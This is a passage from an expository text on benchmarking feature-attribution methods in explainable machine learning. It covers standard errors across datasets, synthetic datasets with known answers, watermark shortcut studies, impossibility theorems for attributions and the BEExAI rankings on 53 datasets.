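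A common mistake is to pool all the rows as if they were independent. For eight datasets of 1,000 rows, this gives a standard error of 0.0035, about a tenth of the correct one. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) recommends hierarchical models because they account for the clustering of results from the same benchmark problem. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, says that reducing each dataset to one average throws away information about how noisy that average is. A hierarchical model keeps this information, which is useful when the datasets have different numbers of rows.

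Even with a good statistical model, a benchmark with very few datasets provides little evidence. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes that machine-learning studies typically include as few as three to five datasets, and that the rank tests usually recommended for comparing methods across datasets are hardly applicable to so few. For example, if one method wins on all five datasets, the two-sided p-value of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is 0.0625. This is the lowest possible value with five datasets, so the test can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With three datasets, the lowest possible value is 0.25.

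The datasets in a benchmark are themselves a sample. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) warns that a broad goal can become synonymous with performance on a small collection of benchmark datasets.

### The standard errors in OpenXAI

OpenXAI reports very small standard errors, between 0.002 and 0.007, for the prediction gap on its neural networks. Its tables describe them as errors across 1,000 test rows, which cannot be right for the Pima diabetes data because it has only 768 rows in total. A 20 per cent test split would have 154 rows, and the reported accuracy of 77.92 per cent matches 120 correct out of 154. Because this test set is so small, the standard errors for Pima are among the largest.

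On HELOC, LIME's average prediction gap is 0.037 higher than SHAP's. Based on the printed errors, the standard error of this difference is about 0.004 if the two scores vary independently. Both methods explain the same rows, so the true figure may be different. This is strong evidence that LIME would also score higher than SHAP on other HELOC applications with this network, but it isn't evidence about a new dataset. To predict the result there, we need to know how much the difference varies between the datasets in the collection.

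| Dataset | LIME's prediction gap minus SHAP's |
|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.162 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.048 |
| HELOC | 0.037 |
| Synthetic | 0.025 |
| COMPAS | 0.018 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.018 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.015 |
| German Credit | −0.007 |

The mean across the eight datasets is 0.040 and the standard deviation is 0.052, which gives a standard error of 0.018, about five times the error for HELOC alone. Row noise accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance between the eight numbers, so explaining more rows would hardly change the standard error.

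LIME's lead is fairly consistent in direction but very uncertain in size. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean lead runs from −0.004 to 0.083, and it is this wide mostly because of the large difference on Adult Income. The Wilcoxon test, which gives that difference less weight because it uses ranks, has a p-value of 0.016. A reader could reasonably expect LIME to have the larger prediction gap on another dataset of this kind. That would not by itself show that LIME is more faithful, because the prediction gap favours methods that estimate slopes.

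Since each dataset has only one trained network, some of the variation in the table may come from training. If training again changes the difference with a standard deviation of s_T, then r trained models per dataset add a third part to the variance:

s_T²/(mr)

With s_T = 0.05 and one model, the standard error for a claim about one dataset rises from 0.009 to 0.051, and explaining more of its rows would barely reduce it. Researchers could explain 100 rows instead of 1,000 and use some of the computing time saved to train more models.

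### The case for small datasets

Small datasets make it practical to retrain models, redraw rows and test many settings, and to compute exact Shapley values if there are few features. A small dataset can also be more informative than a large one. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) introduced MNIST-1D, whose examples are 20 times smaller than those of MNIST. Linear, nonlinear and convolutional models reach 32, 68 and 94 per cent accuracy on it, while all three reach at least 94 per cent on MNIST.

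In *SVEA*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis benchmarked explanation methods on MNIST-1D. Each example is a 40-point signal containing a short pattern for one of the ten digits, with random shifts, distortion and noise. They trained a small convolutional network on 4,000 signals, and it classified 87.7 per cent of the other 1,000 correctly.

Their main test cuts a 12-point window around the point that an explanation method scores highest, trains a linear classifier on the windows alone, and uses the classifier's accuracy as the method's score. On the full signals, a linear classifier reaches only 29.7 per cent accuracy because the pattern's position varies between signals. If the explanation method finds the pattern, the windows align it across signals and accuracy rises. Two other measures track how the network's confidence changes when it receives only the window. "Drop" is the loss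 of confidence, so a low value is good, and "increase" is the share of signals on which confidence rises.

| Method | Classifier accuracy, % | Drop, % | Increase, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 66.4 | 7.64 | 41.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.1 | 9.85 | 40.4 |
| SISE | 61.5 | 12.19 | 38.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 59.0 | 17.81 | 33.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 47.6 | 26.18 | 36.4 |
| Score-CAM | 42.1 | 27.03 | 28.9 |
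| XGrad-CAM | 39.3 | 24.69 | 37.7 |
| Gradient | 32.7 | 29.54 | 29.6 |

RISE and SISE mask parts of the input and observe the output, and the CAM methods are relatives of Grad-CAM.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues argue that researchers can run these tests within minutes before moving to larger datasets. The tests are indeed fast, since training the linear classifier takes 17.9 seconds on average without a graphics processor. But they publish no error bars, even though the main advantage of a fast benchmark is that researchers can repeat it many times. With 1,000 test signals, the difference between two accuracies near 65 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points if their errors are independent. RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients could easily be due to chance, but Grad-CAM++'s 11-point lead over Grad-CAM is too large for that. Training the linear classifier 100 times for each of the eight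 methods would take about four hours. Researchers could also retrain the network and generate new signals each time.

It is less clear that the scores measure faithfulness. Each window depends only on the highest-scored point, so the other 39 scores have no effect on the result. If that point lies at one end of the pattern, the window can cut off the other end, and the method loses accuracy even if the network relies most on the end the method found. A procedure that picked the most pattern-like part of the signal without using the network might also do well, and the benchmark has no such baseline.

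The order of the methods by classifier accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.93 with their order by drop and 0.79 with their order by increase. This agreement doesn't rule out a poor choice of window, which would affect all three measures because they use the same windows.

There is also little reason to expect the ranking to hold on large images. Sattarzadeh and colleagues say that some methods may perform differently at larger scale, and they cite earlier findings that Integrated Gradients, second in their table, does poorly there. They add that RISE, first in the table, is extremely slow on images, which a small benchmark cannot reveal. SVEA has m = 1 in the variance formula, and adding more signals would not change that.

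SVEA is therefore better suited to finding errors than to choosing a method. If a method cannot locate a pattern in 40 points, researchers have good reason to look for a bug or a poor setting before they spend money on a larger test. Exact Shapley values can also be computed if the points are grouped into ten segments of four, because 40 separate points have about a trillion possible subsets. Ten segments have only 1,024 per signal, which requires about a million model outputs for the whole test set.

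## Constructed datasets with known answers

A program constructed the signals in MNIST-1D, so researchers know where each pattern lies. With constructed data, researchers can change one property, such as the correlation between features, while keeping the number of features, the number of rows and the labelling rule the same. Two real datasets usually differ in all of these at once. Researchers also know which features determine the label, because they wrote the rule. But an explanation describes a trained model, which may not follow the rule.

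### When the answer key is wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong*, a paper on explanations of graph neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with the example from the first section, in which the labels depend on features A and B but the model relies on C and D.

Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A and B are independent, C has a correlation of 0.95 with A, and D has the same correlation with B. The label is positive when A + B is above zero, so the answer key lists A and B. A model that uses C + D in place of A + B gets 90 per cent of the labels right.

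A faithful explanation of this model lists C and D, which gives it a top-2 agreement of 0 with the answer key. A random list of two features would average 0.5, and an unfaithful explanation listing A and B would score 1. A win on this dataset is therefore evidence that the winning method is less faithful than the others.

A model trained on all four features would rarely ignore A and B, since they predict the label better. It is more likely to use some of each. Suppose the outcome equals A, and researchers fit a ridge regression to A and C, adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared error. The fitted model has a coefficient of 0.64 for A and 0.31 for C. It still explains 98.7 per cent of the variation in the outcome, but an answer key that gives C a score of zero is wrong about this model.

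### Separated clusters and independent features

One response is to design data on which a model can predict well only by following the rule. Agarwal and colleagues wrote SynthGauss for this purpose and used it to generate OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, which has 5,000 rows and 20 features. SynthGauss places the rows in well-separated clusters. Within each cluster, the features vary independently with a variance of 1. The first cluster centres lie 6 units from the origin, each along a different feature's axis.

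Each cluster has its own labelling rule. For cluster k, SynthGauss draws a mask m, which includes each feature with a probability of 0.25, and a weight w for each feature between −1 and 1. The label then depends on

Σⱼ mₖⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ

The mask is the correct explanation for every row in the cluster, and with 20 features it includes five on average.

The accompanying theorem states that the most accurate model trained on such data will follow the correct explanation in each cluster. The paper's main text makes the stronger claim that any accurate model will. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object in *XAI-Units* that training produces imperfect models, which the theorem does not cover.

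The difference between the features that determine the labels and those a model uses can matter even when the model makes few errors. Suppose the label in one cluster is positive when x₁ + 0.1x₂ is above zero, and the features average zero there. A model that uses x₁ + 0.1x₃ instead gets 95.5 per cent of the labels right, but a faithful explanation of it would include x₃, which is not in the mask. Such small weights are common in SynthGauss. A cluster with five influential features has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one with a weight below 0.1 in size.

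The masks can also leave out features that even a perfect model needs. Suppose one cluster has its centre at x₁ = 6 and the other at x₂ = 6, and the label depends on x₃ in the first and x₄ in the second. The model needs x₁ and x₂ to tell which rule applies. A Shapley value that compares a row with the whole dataset correctly gives them some credit, but that credit counts as an error when scored against the mask. The gradient avoids this problem because a small change in x₁ does not move a row into another cluster.

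OpenXAI's published agreement scores don't depend on any of this, because even on the synthetic data they are for explanations of a logistic regression, which has the same coefficients in every cluster.

SynthGauss omits the cause of the original problem, correlation between features within clusters. In real loan records, features such as balance, credit limit and utilisation are correlated. A method that handles correlated features badly may score no worse on SynthGauss for it.

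### Networks built by hand

Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network computes a known function. They pair each network with data that test one kind of behaviour. In one test, a feature cancels the effect of another, as a fever-reducing drug can make a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, a value of zero matters, as it would for a patient's heart rate.

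The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) of six methods on the hand-built networks, averaged over five trials of 1,000 rows each.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | Boolean OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
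| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

No method performs best on every test. The weighted sum does not separate the methods at all, for much the same reason that logistic regression did not separate the gradient methods in OpenXAI.

Knowing exactly what a network computes does not settle which attribution is correct. In the interaction test, the weight of one feature depends on the category of another. For example, a credit model might give salary a weight of 1 for younger applicants and 3 for older ones. For an older applicant with a salary of 0.5, the output is 1.5, and input times gradient gives salary a score of 1.5. Since this method has no error on the test, the answer key must also give salary a score of 1.5.

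Exact Shapley values with a zero reference would be 1.0 for salary and 0.5 for age group, because they split the interaction effect between the two features. Shapley value sampling would therefore have an error here even with unlimited samples. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, so its larger error probably comes from the estimator or from too few samples.

Hand-built networks are very good at exposing software faults, including one that a benchmark with only trained networks would have missed. The fault appeared in a test where some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. These features cannot affect the predicted probabilities, so their attributions should be zero. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built networks but 0.002 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation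 step that Captum applied to the wrong output. When they corrected this, the error on the hand-built networks fell to zero.

But the way researchers build a network can affect the ranking. On the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built networks and 0.060 on trained ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that their construction pushes the gradients to zero when features conflict, while a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons. If so, the hand-built test exaggerates how much this weakness matters in practice. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

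The original objection also applies once researchers train a model. Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of network on images of shapes and dinosaurs over textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common. About 95 per cent of the attribution fell on the foreground object for a convolutional network, compared with about 70 per cent for a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. The transformer may have used the background more, or the methods may explain transformers less faithfully, and researchers can't tell which from knowing where the object is.

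### Pasted objects and relative importance

A third approach is to establish only that a feature matters more to one model than to another. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) does this with BAM, a set of 100,000 images. Each image has an object, such as a dog or a backpack, pasted onto a scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. All ten objects appear equally often in all ten scenes, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene.

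Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7 per cent, about chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. A faithful explanation method should therefore give the object more importance in the first network than in the second.

They used three measures:

- Model contrast is the average importance of the object in the object network minus its importance in the scene network.
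- Input dependence is the share of images where the scene network's explanation gives the pasted object less importance than the piece of scene it covers.
- Input independence starts with a patch that looks like a dog but has been adjusted to leave the network's output almost unchanged. It is the share of images where adding the patch changes the importance of that region by less than 10 per cent.

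The gradient did well on input dependence and input independence but had low model contrast. Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network, changed little between models. Yang and Kim conclude that the choice of method should depend on which measure matters for the application.

Two of these measures can penalise a correct explanation. A larger model contrast counts as better, but nobody knows how large the difference should be, so a method that exaggerates it can beat one that gets it right. For input independence, suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂, and a patch changes both values from 0 to 2. The output stays at 0, but the correct contributions change from 0 and 0 to 2 and −2. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores in their maps, so the average importance of the region rises from 0 to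 1 and a correct attribution fails.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance in ten steps, using ten networks. They pasted a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog helps to identify bamboo forests if it appears only there, but not if it appears in every class. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when it had appeared in one to six classes, but by at most 2 points when it had appeared in seven or more. The ten networks therefore provide closer to two levels of importance than ten.

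BAM uses real photographs and trained networks, so it gives up less realism than the other two replies. Its pasted objects still look out of place, and each can appear anywhere in a scene, whereas real objects tend to appear in particular places. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is a good reason to use BAM to rule methods out, but they don't guarantee that a method that does well on BAM will do well on natural images.

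### What correlation does to the scores

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) deliberately vary the correlation between features. In the main experiments of their benchmark, XAI-Bench, each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, which they raise from 0 to 0.99. Because they know the distribution, they can calculate the expected value of a missing feature given the others, which they could only estimate on real data. With two features, the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂, and the remaining variance of x₁ is 1 − ρ².

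Faithfulness scores generally fell as correlation rose. When the labels were a linear function of independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. LIME's score fell by as much as 90 per cent when ρ reached 0.99. MAPLE, which combines local linear models with decision trees, was fairly stable on two of the other types of data.

These drops don't necessarily mean that the explanations got worse, because the metric also changes with ρ. The metric replaces each feature with its expected value given the others, then correlates the resulting changes in output with the attribution. Suppose the model is 2x₁ + x₂ and a row has x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 1.1.

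| Correlation | Change when x₁ is missing | Change when x₂ is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The model and the row are the same in both cases. At a correlation of 0.99, removing either feature has little effect because the other almost replaces it. With more features, the score depends on how far each feature is from the value predicted from the others. A method that correctly measures contributions relative to an average row need not give the same score.

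The correct Shapley values can change with the correlation between features too. In the earlier example of a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the observational value of x₂ is half the correlation, while the interventional value stays at zero. A benchmark that raises the correlation may therefore be testing whether a method defines a missing feature the same way the benchmark does.

The next table gives results for a neural network on nonlinear data with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR is a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, and breakDown adds features one at a time, choosing the feature with the largest effect on the output each time. Monotonicity checks whether adding features in the order of the explanation produces steadily changing effects. Infidelity compares the attribution with the effect of noisy changes, and is the only measure here where lower is better.

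| Method | Faithfulness | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Remove and Retrain | Monotonicity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.465 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.651 | 0.810 | 0.455 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.432 | 0.517 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.478 | 0.530 | 0.432 | 0.543 | 0.019 |
| breakDown | 0.110 | −0.127 | 0.329 | 0.562 | 0.126 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.380 | 0.525 | 0.114 |

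SHAPR leads on three measures, though one of these wins is unsurprising because it aims to estimate Shapley values for dependent features. BreakDown has the best monotonicity but does worse than random attributions on three of the other four measures. Liu and colleagues point out that BreakDown chooses features in much the same way that monotonicity tests them. Its lead over random attributions on monotonicity is also only 0.037, with standard deviations of about 0.02.

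Liu and colleagues simulated a wine-tasting dataset to make the data more realistic. They gave 11 features the same correlations as in the real data and labelled each simulated wine according to the most similar real wines. The simulated features still follow a normal distribution, which real measurements may not.

The measures disagreed here as well. When the methods explained a decision tree, SHAPR came closest to the exact Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.945, but it scored 0.549 on Remove and Retrain, below the random baseline's 0.698. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and known answers, but even in their simulations, knowing the distribution was not enough to determine which method was best.

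### Suppressor variables

A feature can improve a model's predictions even when it has no association with the label. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their wheelchairs and wants a model to estimate each patient's weight from the scale reading and the weight of the chair. If heavier patients are no more likely to have heavier chairs, the chair's weight alone doesn't help predict the patient's weight, but the best model subtracts it from the reading.

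| Quantity | Average, kg | This patient, kg | Contribution, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale reading | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| Chair | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Predicted patient weight | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The chair's weight is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the label on its own but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. If the weights of patients and chairs vary equally, the scale reading alone explains half of the variation in patients' weight, and the reading and the chair's weight together explain all of it.

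An attribution of −10 for the chair is correct for this model, but it would mislead someone who took it as evidence that chairs and patients' weights are related. Whether a benchmark should reward or penalise this attribution depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data, which is also how the two versions of the Shapley value differ.

### Simple shapes on noisy backgrounds

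Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, count a feature as important only if it is associated with the label, or if they built it to determine the label. They therefore treat attributions to suppressors as errors. Their images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks, like the pieces in Tetris. There are four classification problems:

- In the linear problem, a T appears near the top left for one class and an L near the bottom right for the other.
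- The multiplicative problem uses the same positions but multiplies the background by the shape instead of adding the two.
- In the third problem, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign, meaning that both are brighter or both darker than the background.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. This gives 12 scenarios of 40,000 images each. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes background pixels outside the shape resemble the background inside it. A model can use the outside pixels to estimate the noise inside the shape and subtract it, as the clinic's model subtracts the chair.

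Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on a logistic regression and two neural networks. They compared the methods with four procedures that ignore the model: random scores, two edge detectors and the image itself.

One measure is precision, the share of the top-ranked pixels that belong to the shape. The other uses the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to move the attribution onto the shape when work is the amount moved times the distance:

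score = 1 − distance / longest distance in the image

The longest distance in a 64 by 64 image is 89 pixels, so an explanation that places all its importance 10 pixels from the shape can still score 0.89. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter.

Many methods did not clearly beat the simple procedures. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace edge detector did better than nearly all the explanation methods when the shape could move and in the XOR problem, partly because a fairly sharp shape on a smooth background is easy to find by its edges. An explanation method must beat an edge detector to be useful for finding the shape, but a dataset that an edge detector almost solves is a poor test of whether the method gets any information from the model.

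Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. But in several problems the two backgrounds also differ in signal strength and model accuracy. In the linear problem, the shape had a weight of 0.03 with independent noise and 0.02 with smoothed noise, and logistic regression was 89.7 and 100 per cent accurate, respectively. The XOR problem provides a cleaner comparison, because with both backgrounds the shape had a weight of 0.1 and the networks were nearly always right.

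Even a clean comparison would not show that the explanations became less faithful. If the model uses background pixels to remove noise, a faithful attribution should include them, but it will score lower for doing so. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might use only some of the pixels in a shape, and that their measures only partly account for this. XAI-TRIS is therefore more useful to someone who wants to find features related to the outcome, such as signs of disease in a scan, than to someone who wants to audit a model.

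### Watermarks that do and do not predict the class

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported that an explanation of a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than the other. This became a well-known example of an explanation revealing a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations highlight such a watermark because the model relies on it.

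The experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs in three training conditions. In the first, 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark. In the third, no training image had it. Each condition had 25 trained networks, using five random splits of the data and five weight initialisations.

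The next table shows their average AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher dog score than a random cat photograph. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Watermark in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
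| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first group of networks relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The second group did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then explained the predictions with five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. In all three training conditions, this ratio was about 2 for test images with a watermark and about 1 for those without.

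The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two conditions, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a similar pattern.

Given these results, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut. If a method highlights the watermark almost as strongly in networks that don't rely on it to predict the class as in networks that do, the highlighting has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The horse classifier may well have relied on its watermark, but the explanation might have looked much the same if it hadn't.

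The paper's broader claim, that the attributions are largely independent of the model, is harder to establish from this ratio. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging, which hides whether contributions add up or cancel. Two watermark pixels that contribute +1 each push the prediction towards "dog", while contributions of +1 and −1 have no net effect, but the average absolute importance is 1 in both cases. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class might use some pixels to cancel the watermark's effect on others, and then high absolute importance would be correct.

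The explanations for the third group of networks are not clearly unfaithful either. These networks were trained on images without the watermark, yet their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 84.7 per cent when it appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, so explanations should give it some importance. A more direct test would add the watermark to each image, record how much the output changed and compare that change with the sum of the signed attributions in the watermarked area.

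Another experiment gives better evidence that the methods respond to something other than the content of the image. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The content stayed the same, and the networks classified the images about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding a watermark now lowered the importance of the watermarked area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients did the same in the first two training conditions. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance.

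The likely cause is the use of zero as a reference. A bright watermark is far from zero under the usual coding and close to zero under the reversed one, so methods that multiply by the distance from zero give it more importance under the usual coding. The same effect makes absent words disappear from explanations of text. If so, the attributions may be correct as comparisons with a black or white image, but few people who look at a heat map have that comparison in mind.

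A second study varied the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Every method except Deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel when images were brighter, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training. Both studies used standard convolutional networks and the methods' default settings, so other networks or reference values might give different results.

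Clark and colleagues warn that planted features that stand out visually can inflate the scores of explanation methods, and recommend making them blend into the background. Planted features stand out in several of the constructed image datasets. For example, a pasted dog has visible edges, and a block on smoothed noise is the sharpest part of the picture. A method can find the brightest or sharpest part of an image without depending much on the model, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness when the planted feature is that part.

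## Whether results carry over from one dataset to another

A benchmark helps someone with a new dataset only if the methods that did well on the old datasets also do well on the new one. Some rankings don't carry over. For example, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP switched order between MNIST and ImageNet. Other rankings hold on dozens of datasets, but often because a method resembles the metric, which is not evidence that the method is more faithful.

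### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what an attribution reveals about how a model behaves for inputs close to a given row of data. In the recourse problem, for example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise the model's output. An auditor might want to know whether changing a watermark would change the output at all.

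The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the row and its average output over the reference values:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − E[f(r)]

If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear and complete. The theorems do not cover OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients, which is not complete because it leaves out the distance from the reference.

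The first assumption is that the feature can vary around the row's value and that some reference values lie outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the row with straight-line behaviour further away. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

Under these assumptions, suppose a user has a rule for deciding from a feature's attribution whether the output rises or falls with that feature. The main theorem states that

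worst-case accuracy on rising models + worst-case accuracy on falling models ≤ 1

A coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 on each side. The limit also applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as "depends on the watermark" and "ignores the watermark".

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the row but have the same attribution. Suppose a model's output depends only on income, the applicant's income is 0.5 and the reference value is 0. Model A rises steadily with a slope of 0.6, so its output is 0.3. Model B rises with a slope of 1.8 until income reaches 0.25, then falls with a slope of 0.6, so its output is also 0.3. Both models output 0 at the reference, so every complete method gives income an attribution of 0.3 in both. But a higher income would raise model A's output for this applicant and lower model B's.

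The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP fails on any particular trained model. Training might rarely produce models like B. But the theorem means that success on any number of datasets cannot guarantee success on new ones without a further assumption about the models people will train on them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also average over simple models of the form f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the row has x = 1. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 30 per cent of these models. Their proposition is that this share lies between 25 and 50 per cent whenever the average square is between 0.5 and 1. That condition seems incomplete, because a single reference value of 0.775 also meets it but gives opposite signs for only 2 per cent of the models. The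 reference values often come from the dataset, so a new dataset can change how informative an attribution is even when the model has the same form.

Evaluating the model directly avoids the problem. If the output cannot change by more than the feature does, five random evaluations have a 92 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Testing ten features together requires about 20,000 evaluations.

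### The same questions on tables and images

Bilodeau and colleagues tested five explanation methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds and explained 20 test rows per network. To check the explanations against the network's actual behaviour, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. For images, they did this with ten sampled pixels.

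SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the images. The researchers suggest that models trained on tables may be simpler, so that a local slope better predicts the model's behaviour over a wider range.

Part of SHAP's poor result on recourse follows from the rule used to turn attributions into predictions. Under this rule, raising a feature is predicted to raise the output if the feature's attribution is above some threshold. In a linear model with weight w, the Shapley value is w(x − average), which has the same sign as w only when x is above average. If the feature's values are symmetric around the average, the sign is right for only half the rows, even though the attribution is exact. A user who knew x and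 the average could recover the right direction by dividing the attribution by (x − average). The same sign problem may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average, since x is never below the minimum.

The image result is harder to explain, because a slope should predict the effect of a small change in one pixel quite well. A confident classifier's output barely moves when one pixel changes, and the researchers report rounding problems with very small changes. But they found similar results for changes of 1 to 50 per cent of the range, so rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

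One result in these experiments did not carry over. Anyone who tested the gradient only on the tabular datasets where it did well would have overestimated its performance on images.

### First places on 53 datasets

Results from a much larger collection of tabular datasets are more encouraging. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) compared explanation methods in *BEExAI* on 53 datasets with 3 to 359 features. They trained a neural network and an XGBoost model on each dataset, explained their predictions for 1,000 test rows and repeated the process with five random seeds. For the neural networks, they counted how often each of six methods came first.

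| Metric | Most first places | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AUC-TP | Shapley sampling, over 59% on each | At most 12% each |
| Monotonicity | Shapley sampling, 33% | DeepLIFT 32%, LIME 28% |
| Infidelity | Gradient, 45% | |
| Sensitivity | Gradient, 52% | Shapley sampling 38% |
| Sparseness | LIME, 73% | DeepLIFT 22% |
| Complexity | LIME, 62% | DeepLIFT 35% |

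The four metrics in the top row replace features with zero. Comprehensiveness removes the top 30 per cent of features and measures the change in output, while sufficiency keeps only those features. AUC-TP tracks the model's predictive performance as more features are removed. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and compares each change in output with the set's total attribution.

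One method came first on 59 per cent of the 53 datasets, whereas each of the six methods would come first on about 17 per cent by chance. Even if these datasets provided only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the difference would be 3.6 standard errors, so the rankings carry over to some extent.

A single dataset would have been a much poorer guide than the whole collection. Given these shares, the method that wins on one randomly chosen dataset also wins on another about 39 per cent of the time. A user who picks Shapley sampling for its overall record can expect it to win on about 59 per cent of similar datasets.

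The best-scoring method still depends on the metric. Shapley values measure the effect of removing features, and Shapley sampling scores best on metrics that remove them. The gradient measures how the model's output responds to small changes in its input, and it scores best on infidelity, which tests the effect of random noise. LIME fits a sparse linear model in this benchmark, so Sithakoul and colleagues expected it to score best on metrics that reward short explanations. These advantages would recur on new datasets even if the winning methods were no more faithful than the others, so 53 datasets may add little to the evidence from one.

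Comparing Shapley sampling with KernelSHAP is more informative, because both estimate Shapley values, so a difference in their scores cannot be explained by one method's definition matching the metric better. On each of the four removal metrics, KernelSHAP came first on at most 12 per cent of datasets. On a dataset of diamond prices, for example, its faithfulness correlation was 0.773, compared with 0.884 for Shapley sampling. Shapley sampling also had smaller errors than KernelSHAP on most of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks. As these packages were set up, Shapley sampling probably gave the more accurate estimates, though the two methods may have used different numbers of model outputs.

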